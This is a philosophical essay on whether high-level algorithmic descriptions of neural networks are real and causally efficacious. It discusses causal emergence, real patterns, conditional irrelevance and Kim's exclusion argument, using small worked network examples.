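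Selection and design usually produce fairly shallow similarities when they act alone. Pens made of very different materials don't dissolve in their own ink, because people wouldn't buy pens that did, but there are no deep scientific laws about pens. The similarities go deeper when there are few ways to do the job. Eyes evolved more than once, and all of them have to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information the light carries, and only some materials allow this.

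On this account, some properties of a category project to new cases much better than others. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that the probability of treating a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them. This held for pigeons seeing colours and people hearing Morse code, and Shepard showed that the same curve would be a good design for a creature. Block would expect it in other evolved creatures too. But some Second World War pilots in unpressurised planes felt pains from old dental work done without anaesthetic, and we have little reason to expect this of a Martian pilot. Block concludes that being a scientific category is a matter of degree and depends on which properties we want to predict. This seems better than Fodor's or Kim's all-or-nothing answer, and it fits the XOR networks, which give the same outputs but respond differently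 to interventions.

Different physical systems can also behave alike for reasons that don't involve selection. Rizi (2025) points out in *What is emergence, after all?* that the transition between liquid and gas follows the same large-scale laws as the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet. This is called universality, and in the strict sense it occurs only near a continuous phase transition, so we can't assume it in trained networks.

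### Whether training plays the part of selection

Basic training, like natural selection, favours results regardless of how they are produced. The loss depends on the network's outputs, so two sets of weights that always give the same outputs have the same loss. The counting network and the difference network give exactly the same outputs on all four inputs. Training on XOR would explain why many different networks compute XOR, but not why they compute it by the same steps.

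If networks do use the same steps, the limits Block describes are probably part of the reason. A network's architecture, its size and the paths gradient descent can take from random starting weights all restrict which solutions it can reach. These limits are weak for XOR because either algorithm needs only two hidden neurons. They may be much tighter for a harder task, just as there are fewer ways to build a computer than a pen.

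In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics of their work on linguistics and language models, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) expect a fair amount of convergence, even between language models and human brains. One critic, Resnik, doubts this because language breaks down into very different subproblems. Resnik warns that the same task can lead to different mechanisms, as when sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a dolphin scientist could still learn a lot from a shark.

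Sun and Toneva's results on the name task partly support both sides, since models mostly resembled others in their own family but not those in the other family. Details of the architecture or training seem to have mattered, as well as the task.

Training also gives no direct reason to expect any particular response in states that never occur. A trained network that gives the same outputs as the hand-built same-or-different network on every input might still respond differently when someone puts it in a state that no input produces. Such responses are more like the pilots' toothache than like Shepard's curve. Training can therefore explain why a description of a network's behaviour applies to other networks trained on the same task, but it gives weaker support to a description of the steps. It gives no reason to prefer Anna's description to Ben's, because both fit the same weights.

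### When low-level changes stop mattering

James Woodward's test for autonomy doesn't require us to compare different systems. In Woodward's *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, the question is when we may replace a large number of low-level variables with a few high-level ones. Let m be the low-level variables, E the effect to be explained, and f the mapping that gives the high-level variable M = f(m). Write E(do(m)) for the effect that follows when we set the low-level variables to m. Then M passes the test if, for all permitted low-level states m and m′,

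f(m) = f(m′) implies E(do(m)) = E(do(m′)).

Once we fix the high-level variable M, low-level changes that don't alter its value make no further difference to the effect. Woodward calls this relation conditional irrelevance because the low-level variables are irrelevant only given M. They still matter, since changing them enough will change M.

Variables can pass this test to different degrees. Total cholesterol fails it, while the temperature of a gas passes almost perfectly, because it hardly matters which molecule has which speed. Rizi gives the relative size of random temperature fluctuations as about 1/√N for N particles, which is 10% for 100 particles and 0.1% for a million.

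In the adding network, Anna's sum passes because the output neuron gives the first two hidden neurons equal weight. If the weights were 1 and 2 instead, (2, 3) would contribute 8 and (1, 4) would contribute 9, although Anna counts both as 5. Her sum would then fail, but the first value plus twice the second would pass. The network's weights, rather than Anna, determine which groupings pass.

This supports Franklin's view that we can explain a higher level's autonomy in lower-level terms without denying that autonomy. His example is a nerve signal, which is autonomous from the motions of individual ions across the cell's membrane. Knoll (2018), in *Still Autonomous After All*, similarly argues that mechanistic explanations don't undermine the autonomy of cognitive science, because they describe how neural mechanisms implement cognitive processes.

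As Woodward acknowledges, whether a high-level description holds still depends on the low level. The equations of fluid flow would not hold if the forces between molecules were sufficiently different, but someone using the equations doesn't have to track those forces. Likewise, Anna's description would be false of a network with different weights, but given this network's weights, she can ignore how her sum divides between the two neurons.

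Ben's sum also passes, as do the total of all three numbers and Carla's three copied numbers, since she merges nothing. In general, a mapping of a whole layer passes if it never merges two states that lead to different answers. The finest such mapping reproduces the low-level description. The coarsest groups states only by the answer they lead to, which explains about as much as saying that a pill causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. Conditional irrelevance alone allows everything between these extremes, so it doesn't settle how much detail a cause should include, a question philosophers discuss as proportionality.

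The test is more selective once someone has chosen a group of neurons. If we look only at the first two hidden neurons and let *c* vary, Anna's sum is the coarsest variable that passes, apart from relabellings such as doubling it. For the last two, it is Ben's sum. Each sum is therefore the uniquely right summary of its own pair, but we still need a reason to summarise one pair and not the other.

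An exact causal abstraction always passes Woodward's test, because two low-level interventions that translate into the same high-level intervention must have the same high-level result. In practice, the test is more useful for finding where an approximate description fails. A researcher can exchange activity between inputs that the description treats alike and see whether the network's answer changes. Average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can stay high despite such failures because it includes many other exchanges.

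The result also depends on the interventions we permit. The description of the same-or-different network passes only if we exclude interventions that put the first two hidden neurons in the state (1, 1), which no input produces.

Often, some low-level details still matter once we have fixed the high-level facts, while others don't. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for such cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about the capital of the state containing Dallas is probably one. The state largely determines the answer, but the city probably has some further effect through the shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found. We could measure that effect by holding the state features fixed and changing the activity that represents the city.

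### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett proposed a different test in "Real Patterns" (1991). A pattern in some data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every bit. The pattern may have exceptions, as long as a description of the pattern plus a list of the exceptions is shorter than the full list. The pattern is real in this sense whether or not anyone has noticed it.

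Suppose the three inputs to the adding network are single digits. There are then 1,000 possible inputs, and the outputs range from 0 to 27, so each output takes five bits to write down and the full list of outputs takes 5,000 bits. For a reader who knows how to add, the description "Add the three numbers" takes fewer than 200 bits at eight bits per character. Addition is therefore a real pattern in what the network does.

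The test also rules out the rock that supposedly runs a traffic light controller, provided we count the length of the mapping. The mapping has to list which colour each of the rock's states stands for, so it grows as fast as the sequence of colours and doesn't make the description any shorter. The contrived mappings in the triviality theorem have the same weakness if they amount to lookup tables. But a mapping's length, like other measures of its complexity, depends partly on the language it is written in.

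Dennett accepted that two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. Each treats something different as noise and bets on what will come next, allowing for some errors. If both patterns are real, both observers make money on their bets, and Dennett thought there need be no further fact about which one has found *the* pattern. The neuron that computes either "not both" or XOR, depending on the threshold, is an example. Each reading leaves out a difference that the other includes, and both correctly summarise the neuron's activity.

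Dennett's observers only watch, but researchers can also intervene on a network. Two patterns that predict ordinary runs equally well may predict different effects of an intervention, as the two XOR algorithms do. Even a record of interventions doesn't favor Anna's description or Ben's, though, because "Add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" is exactly as long as "Add *b* and *c*, then add *a*".

We could also require a description to reproduce the values of the hidden neurons. Carla's would then be the shortest, because Anna and Ben would have to add how each of their sums splits into two numbers. But for a large network, the shortest description that recovers every activation exactly is probably the weights and the arithmetic, which generate all the activations on any input. We can use length to choose between descriptions only after we have decided which data they must reproduce and how many errors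 they may make.

### Grammar as a pattern in language models

Futrell and Mahowald use Dennett's idea to explain how linguistic theory can be true of a language model. A grammar describes real patterns in the sentences that people and models produce, even if no circuit in a brain or network corresponds to each of its rules. They compare grammar with beliefs. Dennett pointed out that people believe things they have never thought about, such as that the moon isn't made of cheese, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to each belief. Describing someone's beliefs still helps us predict what they will do.

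Nefdt and Ladyman object that this may get real patterns backwards. In the Game of Life, a standard example of real patterns, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off and produce complicated patterns, including shapes that travel across the grid. In language, by contrast, the theory is supposed to be simple and the underlying system messy. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are also a simple description of something very complicated. This is a good reply, because a shorter description of the data is possible in either case. Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. This question is harder to avoid, because a model's sentences could follow a grammatical rule whether or not the model computes anything like it.

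Futrell and Mahowald look for evidence about the mechanism in experiments that intervene inside the model. Such experiments have already found structure shared between related grammatical constructions, although Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. Millière, another commentator, is more hopeful that this work will reveal which algorithms language models use. Futrell and Mahowald doubt that the answers will be clean, and suggest that we may have to accept "shades of gray" about which algorithms are real. On their view, a grammar can be a real pattern in a model's sentences even if it is partly unsettled whether the model uses that grammar to produce them.

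## Measuring which level carries the most causal information

Conditional irrelevance rules out some high-level descriptions of a network but leaves many others, which differ greatly in how much detail they include. In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed choosing among levels by measuring how strongly the states at each level determine what happens next. If a coarse description scores higher than the fine one, they call this causal emergence. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel calls causal emergence "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real", where an agent is something with goals and intentions.

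### A system with four states

The original measure is effective information. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its states equally often, let it run for one step, and ask how much the intervention tells us about the result:

EI = H(result) − H(result, given the intervention).

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. For k equally likely results, H is log₂ k, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information between intervention and result.

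In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) analyzes a system with four states, here labeled A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves to any of those three with probability 1/3 each. If it is in D, it stays there.

At the fine level, we set each state a quarter of the time. The result is A with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and B, C and D also have probability 1/4, so the entropy of the result is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If we set A, B or C, the result is equally likely to be A, B or C, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. If we set D, the result is always D, which leaves no uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.585 + 1/4 × 0 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

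We group A, B and C into one state, "shuffling", and set each of the two states, "shuffling" and D, half the time. To set "shuffling", we pick A, B or C at random. The two results are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit, and knowing which state we set removes all of that uncertainty. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, 0.19 more than at the fine level.

Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. A sender who uses fewer signals, chosen so that noise can't turn one into another, may convey more information.

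Causal emergence doesn't require randomness. One of Hoel's examples has six deterministic logic gates in which many states lead to the same next state. Grouping the gates raises the effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits. Most trained networks also compute their activations without randomness, so if they show causal emergence, it will usually be because many states lead to the same next state.

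### Different interventions at the two levels

In the four-state example, we put the system in A, B or C three quarters of the time at the fine level but only half the time at the coarse level. If we use the same interventions at both levels, the advantage disappears:

| How often we set each state | Fine level | Coarse level |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D: 1/4 each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A, B and C: 1/6 each; D: 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

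This holds in general. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, merging states can never increase mutual information if the probability of each merged state is the sum of the probabilities of the states it combines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the probabilities should be calculated this way. Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that this criticism misunderstands the theory.

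Hoel was open about the change of distribution. The 2016 paper says that choosing a coarse model "warps" the distribution of interventions, and suggests that nature may sometimes intervene on a system in a similarly uneven way. Hoel has since added that nobody weights the "on" and "off" positions of a light switch by how many arrangements of atoms make up each one, as we would have to if the fine level always set the probabilities.

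The light switch is a good reason to test "on" and "off" equally often, but not to think that the coarse level has causal powers the fine level lacks. Someone working with all four states can also get the full bit by setting D half the time.

Eberhardt and Lee, whom Hoel lists among the critics of the uniform distribution, also object in *Causal Emergence* (2022) that interventions on Hoel's coarse variables can be ambiguous, as they were for total cholesterol. Suppose that C now has a 10% chance of going to D and otherwise goes to A, B or C at random. The coarse level still carries more causal information, 0.89 bits compared with 0.73. But the effect of setting the system to "shuffling" now depends on which state we pick, because only C can lead to D in the next step. Eberhardt and Lee also object that dropping variables and grouping them can give different models depending on which we do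 first.

It is also doubtful whether effective information is the right measure of causation. *Consilience in Causation* reports that causal emergence also appears with more than a dozen other measures, and that effective information is the most conservative of them. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one formula. However, Hoel says that all these measures use the same two ingredients: how reliably a cause produces its effect, and how far the effect depends on that cause. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated measures would be.

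### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, and in the published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), makes two main changes to the theory. The first is to remove the advantage that effective information gives to levels with more states. For n states, the new score is

effective information / log₂ n,

which is the share of the possible maximum. In the four-state example, the fine level scores 0.81/2 = 0.41 and the coarse level 1/1 = 1.

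The second change is that more than one level can contribute. Hoel follows a path from the fine level to a coarse one and credits each step with how much it raises the score. Merging A and B first raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and adding C to the group raises it to 1. The fine level therefore contributes 0.41, the middle level 0.17 and the coarse level 0.42. Hoel calls a system complex if its gains are spread widely over the levels.

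The new theory also rules out groupings like the leaky one that Eberhardt and Lee object to. Hoel starts a random walk from every state and compares the fine and coarse predictions over five steps. He rejects the grouping if they differ at all.

The path should end at the level with the highest score, or, if several tie, at the one that merges the fewest states, and it should have as many steps as possible. These rules can still allow more than one path. In the four-state example, we could also have begun by merging B and C, or A and C. All three paths have the same scores, but the 0.17 goes to a different middle level in each. Hoel acknowledges that the theory assumes one chosen path and that nobody has yet worked out how to combine several.

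Hoel still recommends setting all the states of each level equally often, but says the theory no longer depends on it. In one of Hoel's examples, the coarse level scores higher even with matching distributions. The same happens here if we set D a quarter of the time at both levels: the score rises from 0.41 at the fine level to 0.81 at the coarse level. But both levels carry the same 0.81 bits, and the score doubles only because we divide by 1 instead of 2.

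Hoel also offers a version of the score that uses plain probabilities without dividing by anything. With matching distributions, it rises from 0.33 at the fine level to 1 at the coarse level because the coarse prediction is easier. We can't predict which of the three states will follow A, only that one of them will. This reliability is useful in a description, but it isn't evidence that the coarse level adds a cause to those at the fine level.

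### Levels that predict their own future

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, don't look for the level with the highest score. (This is Bernhard Geiger, not Atticus Geiger.) They start from the way software runs on a computer. If a program sets c to a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b and not on what individual electrons are doing. A level counts, on their account, if its own past predicts its future as well as the full fine-grained past does. With X for the fine level and Z for the coarse one, the condition is

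I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information. They call this informational closure.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, we pick one of the n molecules at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, it loses one with probability qz/n and gains one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are where, so for 40 molecules we can replace about a trillion arrangements with 41 possible counts.

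Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to what they call causal closure, which means that someone can control a level's future without looking below that level. The result is about causes only if the fine-grained description leaves out nothing relevant. This requirement is a serious limitation in biology, but not for a neural network, where researchers can record everything.

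If we predict from the current state alone, six of the 15 ways to group the states in the four-state example satisfy closure. Five of them leave D by itself, including the one that merges nothing. The sixth puts all four states into one group, which is perfectly predictable because the system never leaves it. Merging only A with D fails, because the next state depends on which of the two the system was in.

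Liu and Zhang (2026) also point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that collapsing everything into one state passes this sort of test. Rosas and colleagues mention two more awkward cases. A variable that is pure noise passes, because it can't be predicted from the fine level either, and two exact copies of one process count as two levels.

They solve this by comparing what the levels compute. For each level, they group together all pasts that lead to the same predictions and record how the system moves between these groups. Noise is then equivalent to a constant, and copies are equivalent to each other. In the four-state example, five of the six closed levels reduce to the same two groups, "shuffling" and D, so they carry out the same computation, while the sixth carries out none.

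So for Hoel, the coarse level carries more causal information than the fine one, while for Rosas and colleagues it is a shorter description of the same computation. Hoel objects that closure only identifies valid compressions and doesn't measure what a level contributes. This is accurate, but validity is a large part of what we want from a description of a network. The greater difficulty is that closure doesn't single out one level. Rosas and colleagues arrange the levels that satisfy closure in a hierarchy, from the finest to the trivial one, and a system can have several useful levels in between.

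### Applying the measures to neural networks

Hoel's worked examples of the new theory have eight states, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Sixteen states can be grouped in over 10 billion. Hoel suggests a shortcut that avoids searching the groupings, but it still needs a table of the probabilities of going from every state to every other. A layer of just 20 on-or-off neurons has about a million states, so its table would have about a trillion entries.

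Activations in modern networks are also rarely just on or off. Before we could set every state "equally often", we would have to decide what range to cover and how finely to divide it, and different decisions give different scores. We would also be setting many states that no input produces, like (1, 1) in the same-or-different network.

Work on networks has so far had more modest aims than choosing between rival algorithms. Hoel cites a 2020 study with Scythia Marrow and Eric Michaud as evidence that a network's effective information changes as it learns. Researchers could therefore use effective information to follow training, but a change over time doesn't show which of two descriptions of the finished network is better. Hoel names the interpretability of deep networks as a future use of the new theory. Rosas and colleagues include a Hopfield network among their examples, but this early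 model of memory uses a formula to set its weights from the patterns to be stored, so it is quite different from a language model trained by gradient descent.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, explain why such measurements would be useful. Researchers often call an ability of a language model "emergent" because it appears suddenly in larger models. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the word should require evidence of new coarse variables inside the network that let us predict what it does without the microscopic details. Researchers can use this standard to look for such variables, but not to choose between two sets that both meet it.

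### What a measure leaves to the describer

The adding network is small enough for us to calculate its effective information. Each input is 0 or 1, and we measure the effect of the hidden layer on the output. Carla's description has eight hidden states, of which one leads to an output of 0, three to 1, three to 2 and one to 3. This gives 1.81 bits. Anna's has six states, because *a* + *b* can take three values and *c* can take two, and gives 1.92 bits. Ben's also gives 1.92 bits. The description that keeps only the total scores highest, at 2 bits.

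That is the least informative description of how the network works, since it groups the hidden states by the answer they lead to. In any network without randomness, grouping states this way gets the highest possible score, which is log₂ k for k possible answers. Choosing the description with the most effective information can therefore lead us away from an algorithm's intermediate steps, which interpretability researchers usually want to find.

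Anna's and Ben's descriptions would still tie under any other measure that depends only on the network's arithmetic. The network treats its three inputs alike, so swapping the first and third neurons leaves it unchanged and turns Anna's description into Ben's. We could break the tie by varying *c* over a wider range than *a*, but the preference would then come from our choice of interventions.

The result also depends on the starting level. Suppose we find that D consists of three states that shuffle among themselves, just as A, B and C do. The coarse level is unchanged, but the fine level now has an effective information of 1 bit, so there is no longer any causal emergence. Hoel's new score is still higher at the coarse level, at 1 compared with 0.39 at the fine level. But we could increase that gain too by dividing the states further into ones that differ in no relevant way.

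Liu and Zhang conclude that emergence is always relative to a way of grouping states and to the property someone wants to improve. Searching for the best grouping makes the result depend less on the observer, but only once the property and the permitted groupings are fixed, and even then more than one grouping may be best. This is compatible with objectivity, because two researchers who agree on a starting level, a distribution of interventions and a formula can't reasonably disagree about the score. They can still disagree about those three choices, though, and can't use the score to settle them.

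## Answering the objection that the lower level does all the causal work

Hoel's comparison of how much causal information different levels carry assumes that higher levels can cause things. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that they can't, unless they are identical to the lower level. Kim wrote about minds and brains, but his argument also challenges the claim that a network answered "no" because it had detected a difference. The weights and the input already determine the answer, so detecting a difference seems to contribute nothing further.

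### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim set out the argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and refined it in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). Its target is non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones but aren't identical to them. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, reconstruct the 2005 version, which starts from five claims that Kim thinks can't all be true:

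- **Irreducibility.** No mental property is a physical property.
- **Supervenience.** Whenever something has a mental property, it also has a physical property that guarantees the mental one.
- **Closure.** If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
- **Causal efficacy.** Mental events sometimes cause other events.
- **Exclusion.** An event never has two sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination, as when two assassins each fire a fatal shot.

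Suppose the thought of a lemon causes the thought of lemonade. By supervenience, some brain state guarantees the lemonade thought, and Kim argues that the lemon thought can cause the lemonade thought only by causing that brain state. But another brain state guarantees the lemon thought, so Kim counts that state as a sufficient cause of the later brain state too.

The later brain state now has two sufficient causes, and by irreducibility they are distinct. The earlier brain state can't occur without the lemon thought, so this case differs from that of the two assassins, who could each have acted without the other. By exclusion, only one of the two can be a cause, and Kim rejects the thought. A non-reductive physicalist must therefore either accept that thoughts cause nothing or give up irreducibility.

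### The argument applied to a network

Suppose the same-or-different network receives the input (1, 0, 0, 0), in which the first pair differs and the second matches. The first two hidden neurons hold (1, 0), the output neuron computes 0.01, and the answer is "no". In the algorithm, B1 has the value "different". Supervenience holds because the mapping computes B1 from those two neurons. Closure also holds, because the arithmetic uses only weights and activations.

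Irreducibility is more doubtful. On these inputs, "different" is the property of holding two values that add up to 1. The next layer gives the two neurons equal weight, so it responds only to their sum. That answers an objection Kim might raise, that the property is just a list, "(1, 0) or (0, 1)", and lists aren't real properties. In a single network, then, the high-level state may just be a fact about the activations, in which case the argument lacks a premise it needs. The premise can still hold if "different" means a state that other networks share, because those networks may have it in quite different neurons.

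Exclusion is doubtful too, because two sufficient causes don't compete if they are closely enough related. Melnyk, in a review of Kim's *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, points out that drinking five whiskies is sufficient to make someone tipsy, and so is drinking the alcohol in them. These causes aren't identical, because whisky isn't pure alcohol, but they aren't independent causes of the tipsiness either.

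Kim answered that if the thought and the brain state were both sufficient, the thought should still have its effect without the brain state, and a physical event would then have no physical cause. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, replies that without that brain state, the thought might have had a different physical basis. Likewise, in the network, if we remove (1, 0) but keep "different", the neurons hold (0, 1), and ordinary arithmetic still leads to "no".

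Marras and Yli-Vakkuri find that Kim's argument tacitly assumes that the occurrence of a thought and the occurrence of its brain state are two events whenever the properties are distinct. Many non-reductive physicalists would say that there is one event with two properties, so there are no separate events to compete as causes. On their view, the network's holding (1, 0) and its registering a difference are one event. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle which of the event's properties mattered causally. In an example Block takes from Fred Dretske, a singer shatters a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The pitch and loudness matter, but the meaning of the words doesn't, and the property of registering a difference could be just as irrelevant to what the network does.

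### Identifying the state with its realiser

Kim's own way out is to give up irreducibility for the properties that allow it. We first define a mental property by its causal role. A belief that it is raining, for instance, might be the state that the sight of rain causes and that makes people take umbrellas. We then find whatever physical state plays this role in a particular creature and identify the belief with it. (Kim thought that this works for beliefs but not for the felt quality of experiences.)

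For the network, we could define "registers a difference" as the state that a mismatched first pair produces and that leads to "no" when the second pair matches. The state with this role is (1, 0) on the input (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1) on the input (0, 1, 0, 0). Both states are activations, so if activations can cause anything, these states can too.

The drawback is that no single property called "different" causes the answer on both inputs. The rule that "different" leads to "no" splits into one rule for (1, 0) and another for (0, 1). Block calls this the fragmentation strategy and asks what justifies it. Diamond and glass have very different molecular structures and break differently, but while rigid, both obey the same law of conservation of angular momentum. Similarly, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same answer because of one fact about the weights, which the two separate rules leave out.

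Defining a property by what it causes creates another problem. If "registers a difference" means "is in the state that leads to 'no'", then saying that this state caused the "no" tells us almost nothing. Beebee argues that the promising solutions to the exclusion problem leave this one unsolved. The mapping avoids the problem here because it defines B1 by whether two neurons hold equal values, without mentioning the answer. We need an experiment to learn that unequal values lead to "no".

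### Causes in proportion to their effects

Stephen Yablo gave a different reply in 1992, arguing that the higher-level property has a claim to be the better cause. He later restated it in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel. A boy named Douglas points at his town at dawn, and clocks boom and the sun rises as though he had ordered it. The clocks' cogwheels already guarantee that they will boom, so his pointing is irrelevant to the booming. But by the same reasoning, his decision to point would be irrelevant to his finger's movement, because his brain already guarantees that movement.

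Yablo thinks the cases differ because Douglas's decision is included in his brain state, as being red is included in being crimson, whereas his pointing is separate from the cogwheels. If a pigeon pecks at crimson patches, nobody concludes that their redness made no difference. According to Bacchini's *Mental Causation* (2011), Yablo also argues that if only the most specific properties had effects, nearly every property would have none, since nearly every property can be made more specific. An earthquake's violence, for example, would have played no part in a building's collapse.

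*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that mental properties aren't related to physical ones as red is to crimson. It holds, for example, that no property can be a specific form of more than one general property. The adding network also breaks this rule, since the hidden state (2, 3, 4) makes Anna's sum 5 and Ben's sum 7, and neither sum is a more specific version of the other. But Yablo's test for causes may not need so close a parallel. It requires a way of saying that one state includes another, and (2, 3, 4) guarantees both sums.

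In this test, a state x screens off a state y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause is proportional to its effect if it screens off every state that includes it and no state it includes screens it off. In the same-or-different network, "different" screens off (1, 0), because the answer would still be "no" if the neurons held (0, 1). "Different" is therefore the better candidate for the cause of the answer.

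It remains the better candidate only while we hold the second pair fixed. Suppose we instead consider the whole state, "the first pair differs and the second matches". This implies a vaguer state, "exactly one pair matches", which screens it off, because the answer would also be "no" if the first pair matched and the second didn't. Applying proportionality here gives us a restatement of the task that omits both comparisons the network makes on the way to its answer.

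Neither Anna's sum nor Ben's includes the other, so they don't compete on Yablo's test. Yablo also considers a stricter rule, superproportionality, under which a cause must screen off every other candidate and not be screened off by any of them. On the input 2, 3, 4, if we hold *c* at 4 and change the first two neurons to (1, 4), Anna's sum is still 5, Ben's becomes 8, and the output is still 9, so Anna's sum screens off Ben's. If we instead hold *a* at 2 and change the other two to (2, 5), Ben's sum is still 7, Anna's becomes 4, and the output is again 9, so Ben's sum also screens off Anna's. Neither sum therefore meets the stricter rule.

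Yablo calls this collective self-destruction. If each candidate had a 50% chance of screening off another, two candidates would eliminate each other 56% of the time, and five would do so 98% of the time. Yablo takes this as a reason to reject the stricter rule. The adding network supports that conclusion, because both sums affect the output.

Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, objects that mental states can also cause effects to which they aren't proportional. In the network, for example, if the objects have the codes 0, 1 and 2, a first pair that differs by 2 makes the output neuron compute 0.02 instead of 0.01. "The gap is 2" is proportional to this number and "different" is not, but it would be odd to deny that the objects' being different helped cause it. Tiehen prefers accounts on which a high-level state and its realiser don't compete as causes at all.

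### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, test exclusion with an exact definition of a cause. F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

1. In every relevantly similar situation with F, G occurs.
2. In every relevantly similar situation without F, G doesn't occur.

The main example comes from experiments in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys about to reach for one of eight targets. A program predicted the target from the neurons' firing rates with 67.5% accuracy. Many different patterns of individual firing give the same average rate, so many patterns can realise the same intention. If a slightly different pattern had realised a monkey's intention, the monkey would still have reached for the same target. The intention therefore meets both conditions, while the exact pattern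 fails the second.

We can test the network in the same way, and here we can make the changes ourselves. With a matching second pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lead to "no", so "different" meets the first condition. If we change the neurons to (0, 0), meaning "same", the answer becomes "yes", so "different" also meets the second condition. The exact state (1, 0) fails the second condition because the answer is still "no" when the neurons hold (0, 1). The high-level cause therefore excludes the low-level one, which List and Menzies call downwards exclusion. Kim expected the reverse.

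That result depends on counting (0, 1) as a relevantly similar alternative to (1, 0), which is not obvious. To get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by changing the input, we have to change both objects in the first pair. Changing either one alone makes them match and gives (0, 0). In activation space, (0, 0) is also closer to (1, 0), at a distance of 1 compared with about 1.41 for (0, 1). If only the nearest alternatives count, the answer would have changed had the neurons not held (1, 0), so (1, 0) and "different" are both causes. List and Menzies prove that both levels can be causes in this way. "Different" is a cause whether or not (0, 1) counts as relevantly similar, but it is the only cause only if (0, 1) does count.

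A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one, as Kim had in mind. Suppose the objects have the codes 0, 1 and 300, and the second pair differs by 1. The network answers "yes" if the first pair also differs by exactly 1, and "no" if its gap is 0, 299 or 300. "The first pair differs" fails the first condition for causing "yes", while "the first pair differs by 1" meets both, so the more specific state is the cause. The same would be true of a pigeon that pecked only at crimson.

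Researchers therefore have to find out for each network whether a high-level state is a cause. This makes List and Menzies' reply more useful for interpretability than a general defence of higher levels. It also fits the approach of Geiger, Harding and Icard, who explain an outcome by finding what makes a difference to it. But the definition is hard to apply strictly to a trained network, because it must hold in every relevantly similar case, and List and Menzies set aside causes that only make an effect more likely. Researchers who accept an approximate description need to decide how many exceptions a cause may have.

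Kim would say that difference-making is the wrong notion of cause, because real causes produce their effects. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means guaranteeing the effect, then a man who takes contraceptive pills produces his own failure to get pregnant. For a network, someone could say that activations produce the answer because the program multiplies them by weights, while it doesn't multiply the high-level state "different" by anything. But the chip does the multiplying with voltages, not numbers, so by that standard the activations don't produce the answer either.

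### Whether activations would lose their causal power too

An activation is a high-level description of hardware. A chip stores the number 1 as a pattern of bits that depends on the number format. Each bit corresponds to a range of voltages, and countless arrangements of electrons give a voltage in that range. If "different" causes nothing because the activations do all the causal work, then by the same argument the activations cause nothing because the bits do all the work, and the bits cause nothing because the voltages do.

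Block objects that, if the exclusion principle were true, causal powers would drain down to the lowest level of physics, and physicists haven't established that there is one. If there isn't, causal powers would drain away forever and nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a lawyer for tobacco and asbestos companies who argues that it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death, because it is an open question whether there is a lowest level. A court should reject this argument, so Block concludes that something is wrong with the exclusion principle.

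Kim replies that the mental, neural and atomic properties of Socrates all belong to one level because they are all properties of Socrates. Block answers that this only changes the meaning of "level", because causal power can still drain from one family of properties to another. Kim also replies that a property such as being made of certain parts in a certain arrangement is identical to that arrangement, as water is to H₂O, so its causal power cannot drain away. But this works only if each property corresponds to one arrangement. An activation of 1 corresponds to many arrangements, so its causal power would be no safer from draining than that of "different".

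Someone could still hold that causes exist only at the lowest level, if there is one, and so deny that "different" causes anything. But that view gives no reason to prefer a description in terms of activations to one in terms of an algorithm, because activations aren't the lowest level either. Anyone who uses the objection against the algorithm alone has to explain why it doesn't also rule out activations as causes.

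### Changing the high level without changing the low level

Carl Craver and William Bechtel argued in 2007 that causes and effects belong to the same level, and that levels are related by constitution. When a wheel rolls downhill, its atoms move too, but the rolling doesn't push them, because their movement is part of the rolling. Molina Marchese describes causation as horizontal and constitution as vertical. In the network, (1, 0) constitutes "different" rather than causing it, and both are present at the same moment. Causation runs from one layer to the next.

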